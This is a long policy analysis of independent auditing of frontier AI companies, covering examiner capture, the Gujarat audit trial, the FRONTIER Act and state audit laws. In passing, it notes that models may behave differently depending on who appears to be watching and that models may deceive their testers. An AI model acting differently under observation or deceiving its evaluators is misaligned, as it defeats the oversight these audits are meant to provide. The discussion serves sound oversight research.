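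AAL-1, the recommended baseline, would not settle this claim because it focuses on one system and, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, gives little confidence about internal deployment. AAL-2 could support the claim for the systems the auditor sampled.

Developers have some good reasons to resist access this deep. Live tests can set off false alarms or disrupt real work, and examiners may learn trade secrets. Documents that a company shares with an examiner can also end up in court, as when a federal judge made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. But supervised examiners who work in the company's offices on its laptops may pose less risk than remote ones, because the company doesn't have to give them login details that a thief could use over the internet.

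### Tests that lag behind the models

An examiner with full access still needs good tests, and Krywko reports that there is no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Familiar problems include leaked test questions and tests that measure the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology adds that it is hard to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Models may also behave differently depending on who they appear to be talking to. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't really know how to solve this problem.

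A bad audit may be worse than none if people trust it. The Center for Democracy and Technology has described eight conditions for effective assessment, and it warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could overlook the most serious risks or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

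Much of an audit doesn't require the latest tests of what a model can do. An auditor can apply methods that other industries have used for years to check whether a company followed its release procedure or protected its weights. The auditor can also report that a company's tests are too weak to support its claims, which is useful even if nobody has a better test.

Brundage and colleagues propose a way to keep audit conclusions up to date. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, once or twice a year. They would review new models and serious incidents as they arose, and use software to watch for changes in live systems. A certificate would lapse if the company made a change big enough to undermine it, though experts haven't agreed how big that is. Auditors would make tests harder to game by keeping the questions secret from the developer and deciding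 in advance what counts as a pass.

These measures work better for checking whether a company did what it promised than for deciding whether a model is safe, because auditors can't reliably check for a danger that scientists don't yet have a reliable test for.

### How many people can do the work

Estimates of the supply of examiners are vague. Brundage and colleagues write of a "small pool of technical experts" and Charnock and colleagues of a relatively small number of qualified organisations, but neither group gives a head count. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) describes AI assurance in general as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Officials are still working out what "qualified" should mean. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* is about a workshop the EU's AI Office held on the question.

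As a rough guess based on the cost estimates, auditing the six companies that signed the September accord would require about 20 examiners. This assumes that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, most of it for staff, and that an examiner costs $300,000 a year, so the budget for one audit would cover about three examiners for a year. Finding 20 seems feasible, since the British institute alone has more than 100 technical staff. The six audits would cost about $6 million in total, less than the American center's annual budget.

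The true number could be much higher. Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role. AAL-3 would also require more people, for years at a time. Many people who could do this work already test models before release. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluation organisations may have to take staff off that testing to place them inside companies.

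Auditors can make better use of scarce specialists by sharing them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and hire subcontractors for subjects such as biosecurity. Computer security already has an industry of penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. Former employees of AI companies could also work on narrow technical questions without leading an audit. These arrangements should help, but someone still has to understand how the specialists' findings fit together.

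The shortage also affects when governments should make audits compulsory. If they do it before there are enough examiners, developers will hire whoever is available, and the audits may become a formality. But a large profession may take a long time to form without a requirement, because few people will train for work that nobody has to buy. Brundage and colleagues advise policymakers to watch how many auditors are available as they introduce requirements, and to consider training programmes or help for new firms if there are too few. A government could also start with AAL-2 audits of a few leading developers and extend the requirement as the number of examiners grows.

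## Independence and the ways examiners are captured

Under the White House accord, six AI companies are each to hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. An auditor hired by the company it audits knows that it may lose the job if its report is harsh. Economists have studied similar problems since the 1970s, mostly in government agencies. They call it regulatory capture when an overseer comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees.

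### The theory of capture

The best-known account of capture is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily for" their benefit. Governments can force people to do things in ways companies can't, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Stigler thought most industries would rather keep out rivals than take a subsidy, because they would have to share the subsidy with every newcomer.

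His examples came mainly from transport. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not approved a new trunk airline since 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000-pound loads if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed twice as much if they served only one. Rules like these survive because a railway has a lot at stake, while each member of the public loses too little to take an interest.

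Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture", and they think he exaggerated the power of business. Within about a decade of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines and trucking and adopted environmental rules that industry opposed. His statistics also had other explanations, because a rule that helps an industry may help the public too. States with long rail routes, for example, allowed heavier trucks. Stigler attributed this to weaker opposition from the railways, but those states may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger.

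Later writers have therefore used a stricter definition. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) starts from a definition under which regulation must repeatedly favour the industry over the public interest, and the industry must have intended this and worked for it. Both conditions are hard to prove, because officials can nearly always give a plausible public reason for what they did.

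Kwak focuses on cultural capture, a kind of influence that involves no payment or promise of a job. He argues that regulators are more likely to accept a view from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status or people they know socially. In experiments, participants gave more money to members of their own group even when the researchers had formed the groups arbitrarily. Kwak gives an example from 2010, when staff of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau visited a large financial company. One of its executives introduced himself to someone he took for a bureau official. The person replied, "No, I'm one of you," but worked for the company's banking regulator.

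### Four routes

An AI examiner can lose its independence through money, through its need for access, through careers and friendships, or through rules that the largest developers helped to write.

The accord's auditors are an example of the first. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, makes the same complaint about bills that would license independent verification organizations but let developers choose and pay them. Weil thinks competition will make the verifiers more lenient, not better as the bills' supporters expect, because a developer can look for the one that grades most gently. Government bodies can have this problem too. Kwak describes how the Office of Thrift Supervision, an American banking regulator funded by fees from the institutions it supervised, seems to have attracted them by promising to be lax.

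METR takes no money from AI companies, but it depends on them for access to unreleased models and so has a reason to stay on good terms. An examiner who isn't afraid of losing access can still be misled by relying on the company. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley has written that government agencies acting in good faith may rely on the companies they oversee for information and have no means of questioning it. An AI examiner who sees only the logs a developer selected has the same difficulty.

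Examiners' careers affect their independence because few people understand frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for the same few companies. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that a shared pool of staff can produce groupthink about what the risks are.

The fourth route is through the law itself, which a developer can help write before anyone hires an examiner. In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating a safety bill it had drafted, and the presidential adviser David Sacks objected that it would hurt smaller companies. Even an honest examiner would have to apply the standard in such a law.

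*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is most likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. *Both eyes open* suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than a single public one. That seems right if someone other than the company chooses its examiner. If the company chooses, it needs to find only one lenient examiner, which is easier when there are more to choose from.

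### Effective altruism and the evaluators

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to the companies they would be checking and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Many of the movement's members consider advanced AI a grave danger.

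One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR responded that Christiano joined only after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

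The complaint combines two opposite worries. Someone who believes that AI may destroy humanity has little reason to clear a dangerous model and might exaggerate what it can do. Someone whose friends work at the developer might be too lenient with it. These biases don't cancel out, because the same person could be alarmist about future AI and too trusting of a particular company's managers. Effective altruists at a developer and at its examiner may also agree so completely on which risks matter that neither group looks closely at other risks.

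Anyone can check marriages and job changes, but they don't show that an examiner altered a finding. It is sensible to disclose these ties and keep examiners off cases that involve their spouse or recent employer. Bringing in examiners from outside this community would also help. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. That would remove any reason for leniency but give the reviewers good reason to find fault and to copy what they saw.

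### The price of an honest report

Suppose an audit firm finds a serious problem at a client that is worth $20 million to it in future fees. If the firm reports the problem, it has a 0.5 probability of losing the client, so honesty has an expected cost of

0.5 × $20 million = $10 million.

If the firm clears the client anyway, there is a 0.05 probability that someone finds out and fines it $50 million. The expected cost of leniency is

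0.05 × $50 million = $2.5 million.

A firm that cared only about money would give the false clearance. If d is the probability of being caught, the two costs are equal when 50d = 10, or d = 0.2, and the false clearance is cheaper whenever d is lower than that.

| Situation | Expected cost of honesty | Expected cost of leniency | Honesty pays if the chance of detection is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | $2.5 million | above 0.20 |
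| The firm also sells the client $20 million of consulting | $20 million | $2.5 million | above 0.40 |
| The fine is $200 million | $10 million | $10 million | above 0.05 |
| Someone else assigns the auditor, and the client can't dismiss it | $0 | $2.5 million | above 0 |

Raising the fine costs nothing unless someone cheats, but it deters a firm only up to the value of its assets. A firm with assets of $30 million can't pay a $200 million fine, so leniency would be profitable until the chance of detection reached about 0.33.

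Raising the chance of detection to 0.2 is also hard. An inspector who repeated one audit in five would achieve it only if repeating an audit always exposed a false clearance. If repeats missed half of the false clearances, as they easily might when the tests are unreliable, the inspector would have to repeat two audits in five.

Reputation could help keep auditors honest. If getting caught also cost the firm $30 million in business from other clients, honesty would be more profitable once the probability of detection passed 0.125. But some clients want a lenient auditor, and a reputation for leniency would attract them. The example also leaves out conscience, which surely keeps many auditors honest. A nonprofit like METR would risk losing access instead of fees, and access may be worth even more to an organisation that exists to study unreleased models.

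### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on auditors' incentives comes from a two-year randomized trial in Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the trial with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state's high court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. The plants in the trial chose and paid the private firms that audited them.

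The court's rules failed to keep these auditors honest, even though auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for a false report. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

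The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
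- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit, many of them just below it, where they looked plausible. The new system reduced that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people.

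Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The whole reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because only the dirtiest plants were likely to face a serious penalty if auditors reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of cases where it was only slightly too high.

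Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software so that neither the regulator nor the auditor can influence who audits whom.

The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues doubt that a central fund would have done much without random assignment, because plants could still have chosen a lenient auditor. They also warn that, over time, the people repeating the readings might start to collude with the auditors.

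An AI audit is much harder to repeat than a pollution reading. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, but AI examiners may reasonably disagree about whether a company's safeguards are adequate, and the company may have changed the model between their visits. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, far more than could examine a frontier developer today. I would therefore not expect an 80 percent improvement in AI audits.

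The failure of Gujarat's old safeguards probably applies better to AI. Several proposals for overseeing AI rely on licensing examiners and revoking the licences of lenient ones. Gujarat's rules provided for both and limited how long an auditor could keep a client, but the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results.

### Credit ratings and the 737 MAX

Credit-rating agencies are the usual example of what can go wrong when companies pay their own auditors. Before 2008, banks paid the agencies to rate mortgage-backed securities and could switch to another agency if they expected it to give a better rating. Many securities with top ratings later collapsed.

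Duflo and colleagues cite research on how rating agencies' business interests affected their ratings. Within one agency, the team that monitored existing securities judged them more accurately than the team closer to selling ratings, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Another study compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

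AI differs from this case in ways that make capture both more and less likely. Thousands of securities either paid out or defaulted, so investors eventually learned how good the ratings were. Catastrophes caused by AI should be rare, so a lenient examiner could keep a good reputation for years. But a bank could pass on the risk of a bad security by selling it, while a developer keeps running its own model and would suffer if the model caused a disaster. That gives the developer some reason to want the truth, though probably not enough, because much of the harm would fall on other people. The comparison also fits commercial auditors better than evaluators that refuse developers' money.

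The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, lets some of a manufacturer's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. They know the aircraft well, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, and the FAA staff who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

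Boeing's checkers were its own employees, so the case is more relevant to a developer's internal safety team than to outside examiners. The FAA also had detailed standards and could refuse to certify an aircraft, and the American government has no comparable power over AI models. But outside examiners can make the FAA's mistake if they rely on a developer to tell them what has changed since their last visit. A rule against conflicts of interest wouldn't prevent that, so examiners would need to see the records of changes themselves.

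### Do audit duties favour large companies?

Dario Amodei's November plan, which Sacks called "regulatory capture", included mandatory independent audits. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks argued such fixed costs would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Fixed costs favour large companies. A $1 million audit takes 0.2 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 10 percent at one that earns $10 million. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the same effect in medicine and banking. Large drug companies find it much easier than small ones to afford the proof that a new drug is safe and effective, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank financial reforms led many small banks to close. Such rules can reduce competition even if they make people safer.

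The usual reply is that a law can exempt small companies. California's revenue threshold already does this, and the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require audits only of the largest developers. Sacks had already accepted part of this reply in October, when he wrote that some ideas in Anthropic's draft could be reasonable "if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

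Much of the disagreement is therefore about where to set the threshold. *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Sacks was criticising a threshold of 10^25 training operations, which he put at about a hundredth of the level of the leading models. Like other fixed compute thresholds, it would cover more companies over time unless lawmakers raised it. But a generous exemption carries safety risks. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and strip of their guardrails.

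Stigler observed that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market, so his theory doesn't predict that the biggest companies always win. When the American government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they used each day, and the largest got 3.8 percent. An exemption for AI startups would fit that pattern.

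Anthropic's motives are still open to suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. However, Dean Ball wrote in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that technology companies had seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Anthropic may be an exception, but a rule that suits it counts as captured under Kwak's stricter definition only if the company's influence has turned the rule against the public interest. Higher costs for small companies are a reason to set the threshold carefully, but they don't prove capture.

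### Conflict-of-interest rules and their costs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and they want standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor. Disclosure is easy and alerts readers to possible bias, but it doesn't give the auditor any reason to behave differently.

Brundage and colleagues also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. These make it harder for a company to reward a lenient examiner with a job, and stop people from examining systems they recently helped to build. But they also remove people from a very small profession. If half of the 20 or so examiners needed for six audits had left a developer in the past two years, a two-year ban would halve the supply. It would also exclude those with the most up-to-date knowledge. A narrower rule could bar people only from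 examining their former employer, which would exclude far fewer examiners and still address the most obvious conflicts.

Shares are a simpler problem. An examiner who holds $1 million of a developer's stock loses $50,000 if a bad report lowers the price by 5 percent. A ban on owning shares removes that conflict with little downside for the public, but former employees may hold private-company stock that they can't easily sell, and some would rather keep it than become examiners. Selling should get easier if companies list on the stock market, as Anthropic is preparing to do.

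Bans on side work have precedents in finance. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the Dodd-Frank reforms both limit the other services that auditors or rating agencies can sell to the companies they check. In AI, the difficult case is testing before release. An organisation that a developer pays to test its models may hesitate to criticise that developer in an audit, but a strict ban would force it to choose between testing and auditing, which need the same scarce experts. Lawmakers could allow testing and forbid general consulting, which has less to do with safety and may bring in more money.

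Pooled funding gives examiners more independence because developers no longer pay them directly. Developers could pay a levy into a common fund, and the cost of audits would be negligible for the six companies in the accord. Deciding who controls the fund is harder. A manager who sets examiners' fees too low will get superficial audits, and one who answers to the developers could bring back the conflict of interest. Donations would avoid developers' money, but donors have their own views about AI, which is part of the complaint about effective altruism.

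A common fund also does little if the developer still chooses the examiner. Random assignment removes that choice, and in the worked example it is the only change that ensures an examiner loses nothing by being honest. A neutral body could assign the examiners, perhaps the clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists has proposed. But a specialist in biological weapons might be assigned to a company whose main weakness is computer security, and a new examiner would need months to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex clients, such as those of financial auditors, and AI developers would probably need the same. The body could also draw from a shortlist of qualified teams. But if the list had only three or four teams, developers would soon know all of them, and the examiners would still have friends at the companies.

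Somebody also has to check the examiners. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. Weil objects that governments use private examiners because they lack the expertise such a board would need. Weil would rather rely on insurers, who lose money when they misjudge a risk. The objection is weaker if the board rechecks only a sample of audits. Rechecking one in five, as in Gujarat, would mean about one a year for the six companies. That is affordable, but the board would need people good enough to find what the first team missed, and it might wait years for its first false clearance.

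None of these rules protects an examiner who needs a developer's permission to work. A contract that guaranteed access for a fixed term, whatever the examiner reported, would at least delay the danger until renewal. A legal right of access would remove the danger, but only a legislature can grant that.

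## Four designs for outside oversight

An examiner will report bad news more freely if the developer can't respond by hiring someone else or cutting off access. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed four main ways to arrange this: private verifiers that the government licenses, an industry standards body under public supervision, compulsory insurance, and examiners whom a public body assigns or employs. The last has two versions, which the table lists separately.

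| Design | Who sets the standard | Who picks the examiner | Who pays | What the examiner may see | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed private verifiers | The verifier, within limits the government approves | The developer | The developer | Whatever the work reasonably requires, under the main federal bill | The developer and usually the government; the public gets a redacted copy |
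| Industry standards body | The body, with developers' help and a public supervisor | The body does the examining | Probably the developers, through fees | Undecided | Undecided; some findings may be secret |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, which the developer picks | The developer, through premiums | Whatever the insurer demands before it sells cover | The insurer, and a regulator if the law requires it |
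| Public clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, which accredits auditors | The clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Depends on the law that creates it | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Examination by an agency | The government | The government | The government, unless it charges fees | Models and safety practices | The government |

American legislators have mostly chosen private verifiers or something close to them, so there is actual legal text to judge that design by.

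### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield calls the original version "regulatory markets". As Weil describes it, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators, and every AI developer must pay one of them for oversight. The private regulators design the tests and rules, compete for customers, and answer to the government for the results. The attraction is that officials don't have to write technical rules that will soon be out of date, though they must still notice when a private regulator is failing.

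Dean Ball's "private governance," which he compares to bank supervision, is similar. The main difference is that developers would choose whether to take part. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification, has turned the idea into model legislation. Weil objects that this protection would weaken the incentive that liability gives developers to reduce risk in any way worth the cost, leaving them a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

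### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan for licensed verifiers is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsor it, and the House referred it to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as part of a broader proposal that its sponsors turned into a separate bill. That proposal, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, was a discussion draft from June. It had sections on audits by independent verification organizations (IVOs) and on protecting whistleblowers, but the later bill has no whistleblower section.

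The FRONTIER Act would create two kinds of examination, both limited to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether the framework and the company's practices were good enough.

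The second examination matters more, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, likes this combination because it keeps detailed technical standards out of the statute.

An applicant for a verifier's licence would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would set out the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding that it was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. Because each applicant would propose its own tests, two licensed verifiers could use different ones, and a developer could look for a verifier with an easier standard as well as one that applied its standard more leniently.

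The bill also defines what counts as good enough. A developer must reduce catastrophic risk until a model's anticipated benefits outweigh it, taking account of the size and probability of both. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and the disaster it might cause would do $1 trillion in damage. If the verifier simply compared expected values, the model would pass as long as the probability of the disaster was below

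$50 billion ÷ $1,000 billion = 0.05.

This model would pass the test despite a 4 percent chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, a risk few people would accept. The test also requires the verifier to estimate the benefits, which the developer has an incentive to exaggerate. The Under Secretary could require cautious estimates when setting minimum requirements for assessments, but couldn't change the definition.

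The access rules are stronger. A verifier could demand unredacted records, staff interviews, systems and anything else reasonably necessary, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The verifier would have to describe any serious limit on its access in its report. This access would let the verifier run live tests of safeguards, which outsiders now need permission to do.

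At least every six months, a verifier would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't withhold it. The developer would then have 14 days to say what it would do about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that was enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy. If federal or state officials thought it had redacted too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions against the full text. If a verifier learned that its earlier approval no longer held, it would have to report this within a week.

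The bill does less to make verifiers independent of their clients. The developer would choose its verifier, and nothing in the verification section would stop it from hiring a different one after a harsh report. The Under Secretary would write conflict-of-interest rules, which might help. But only a handful of companies are likely to count as very large, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

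A licensed verifier would also be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious injury caused by the verifier's willful misconduct, which the injured person or their representative would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without this immunity, one disaster could produce claims large enough to bankrupt any small firm, and few would take the work. But the immunity would also leave a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

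The bill gives the government two ways to catch lenient verifiers. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. The Under Secretary could also order a new assessment at any time to try to reproduce an earlier finding. An inspector in the Gujarat trial similarly repeated a fixed share of readings, but under the bill officials could go years without ordering a new assessment.

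Very large developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on the work. The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days after the bill became law to write the licensing rules, so the duty to hire one might not start for 18 months or more. Tying the deadline to the first licence avoids forcing developers to hire unqualified verifiers, but if nobody qualified for a licence, the duty would never start.

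The bill could remove audits that a state already requires. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the clause's targets.

### What the states have passed

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). From January 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor every year.

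The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to have relevant expertise but not a licence. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The audit checks whether the developer has done what the law requires, including following its own framework. An auditor could therefore find full compliance even if the developer's framework was weak.

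The auditor has a right to see all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. Unlike the federal bill, the law doesn't mention staff or systems, so a developer could argue that an auditor may read its test records but not stage a fake attack on its monitors. The developer can also ban note-taking or require the auditor to read documents on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but they make complicated evidence harder to check. State officials receive the report with the company's redactions, so they may know little more than the public does.

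California took almost the opposite approach, writing rules for auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 (Fox-Sowell 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). Weil wrote in July that one of them, Senate Bill 813, had failed for the session, but the state Senate passed an amended version 37–0 on 30 August.

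An early version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. A later version dropped the presumption. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, it would have created a state commission to write standards for audits, including advanced ones for systems that went well beyond the legal minimum. Legislators removed the commission too.

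GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed text. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs, taking account of existing standards, and procedures for suspending bad IVOs. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An IVO may accept a market-rate fee from the company it assesses. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at any company.

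No liability shield remains, and if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an auditor's examination of it under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the court decides how much weight to give it. This is a sensible compromise because it rewards careful companies without protecting those that obtained lenient audits.

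The second law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), regulates the auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells audits of AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state. Auditors can't check their own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client in the previous 12 months. This 12-month restriction is close to the narrow cooling-off rule that would lose the fewest experts. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept one only while they are taking part in the audit, so a company can still reward a lenient auditor with a job soon afterward.

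The auditor must give the company a report that lists any gaps in the evidence or access, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The auditor doesn't have to send the report to the state or publish it.

| Law or bill | Who must have an examination | What the examiner decides | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Very large developers | Whether safeguards are good enough | The full report |
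| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditor | Large developers | Whether the developer follows its own framework | The full report for the Under Secretary, a redacted one for attorneys general |
| Illinois | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Whether the developer obeys the law and its own framework | A redacted report |
| California | Nobody | Whether the controls needed for compliance with state law are in place | Nothing, unless the state investigates the auditor |

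California's laws would matter much more if the state later made audits compulsory. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, calls the laws a first step and expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). The laws could also help with the shortage of examiners, but only if there is demand for audits in the meantime. Illinois may create that demand, since its first audits are due a year before California's registry opens.

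Connecticut is trying the idea on a small scale. Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) describes a pilot in which the consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers to check compliance with state AI and privacy laws. Weil adds that certification will help a company in court but won't fully protect it. Researchers must evaluate the pilot, which could provide the first real evidence on whether verifiers compete by being lenient. Virginia has ordered a study of the model, and in early December the Massachusetts House and Senate were still negotiating a Senate provision.

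### An industry standards body

Brokerage firms in the United States fund their own private regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). This nonprofit writes rules for the firms, inspects them, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA and must approve most of its rules. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a body modeled on FINRA to set standards for frontier AI.

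The main advantage is that developers know how their models fail and which tests are easy to cheat, and a shared body could gather what each has learned. This work is needed because a legal deadline for audits can take effect before the methods are ready. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for requiring third-party audits and severe-risk evaluations that depend on methods nobody has yet developed.

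Critics object that developers would help design their own tests. Rivals would notice if one company rigged a test in its own favour, so the greater danger is that all the companies would agree to leave something out. For example, if no developer could reliably stop its models from deceiving their testers, a strict test for deception would delay every member's next release, giving them all a reason to omit it. A public supervisor could reject a bad test submitted by the body, but it would need considerable expertise to notice that a test was missing.

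FINRA also has thousands of member firms, so it can expel one without much effect on its budget. A body for frontier AI might have six members. If they shared the cost equally, each would provide a sixth of the money and much of the expertise, so it would be hard to discipline any of them. A small group of leading companies could also write standards that new competitors would struggle to meet.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises further questions about bodies of this kind, such as whether they would have guaranteed access to frontier models or depend on each company's permission. It treats these as design problems to solve, not reasons for delay. A partial solution would be to let developers' engineers propose tests while people with no stake in the companies decide which to use and what counts as a pass. The body would then need to pay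 enough to attract independent experts, who are already scarce.

### Compulsory insurance

Weil begins by asking who loses money when an examiner makes a mistake. An insurer that covers an unsafe developer has to pay for the damage, while a verifier that approves the same developer keeps its fee.

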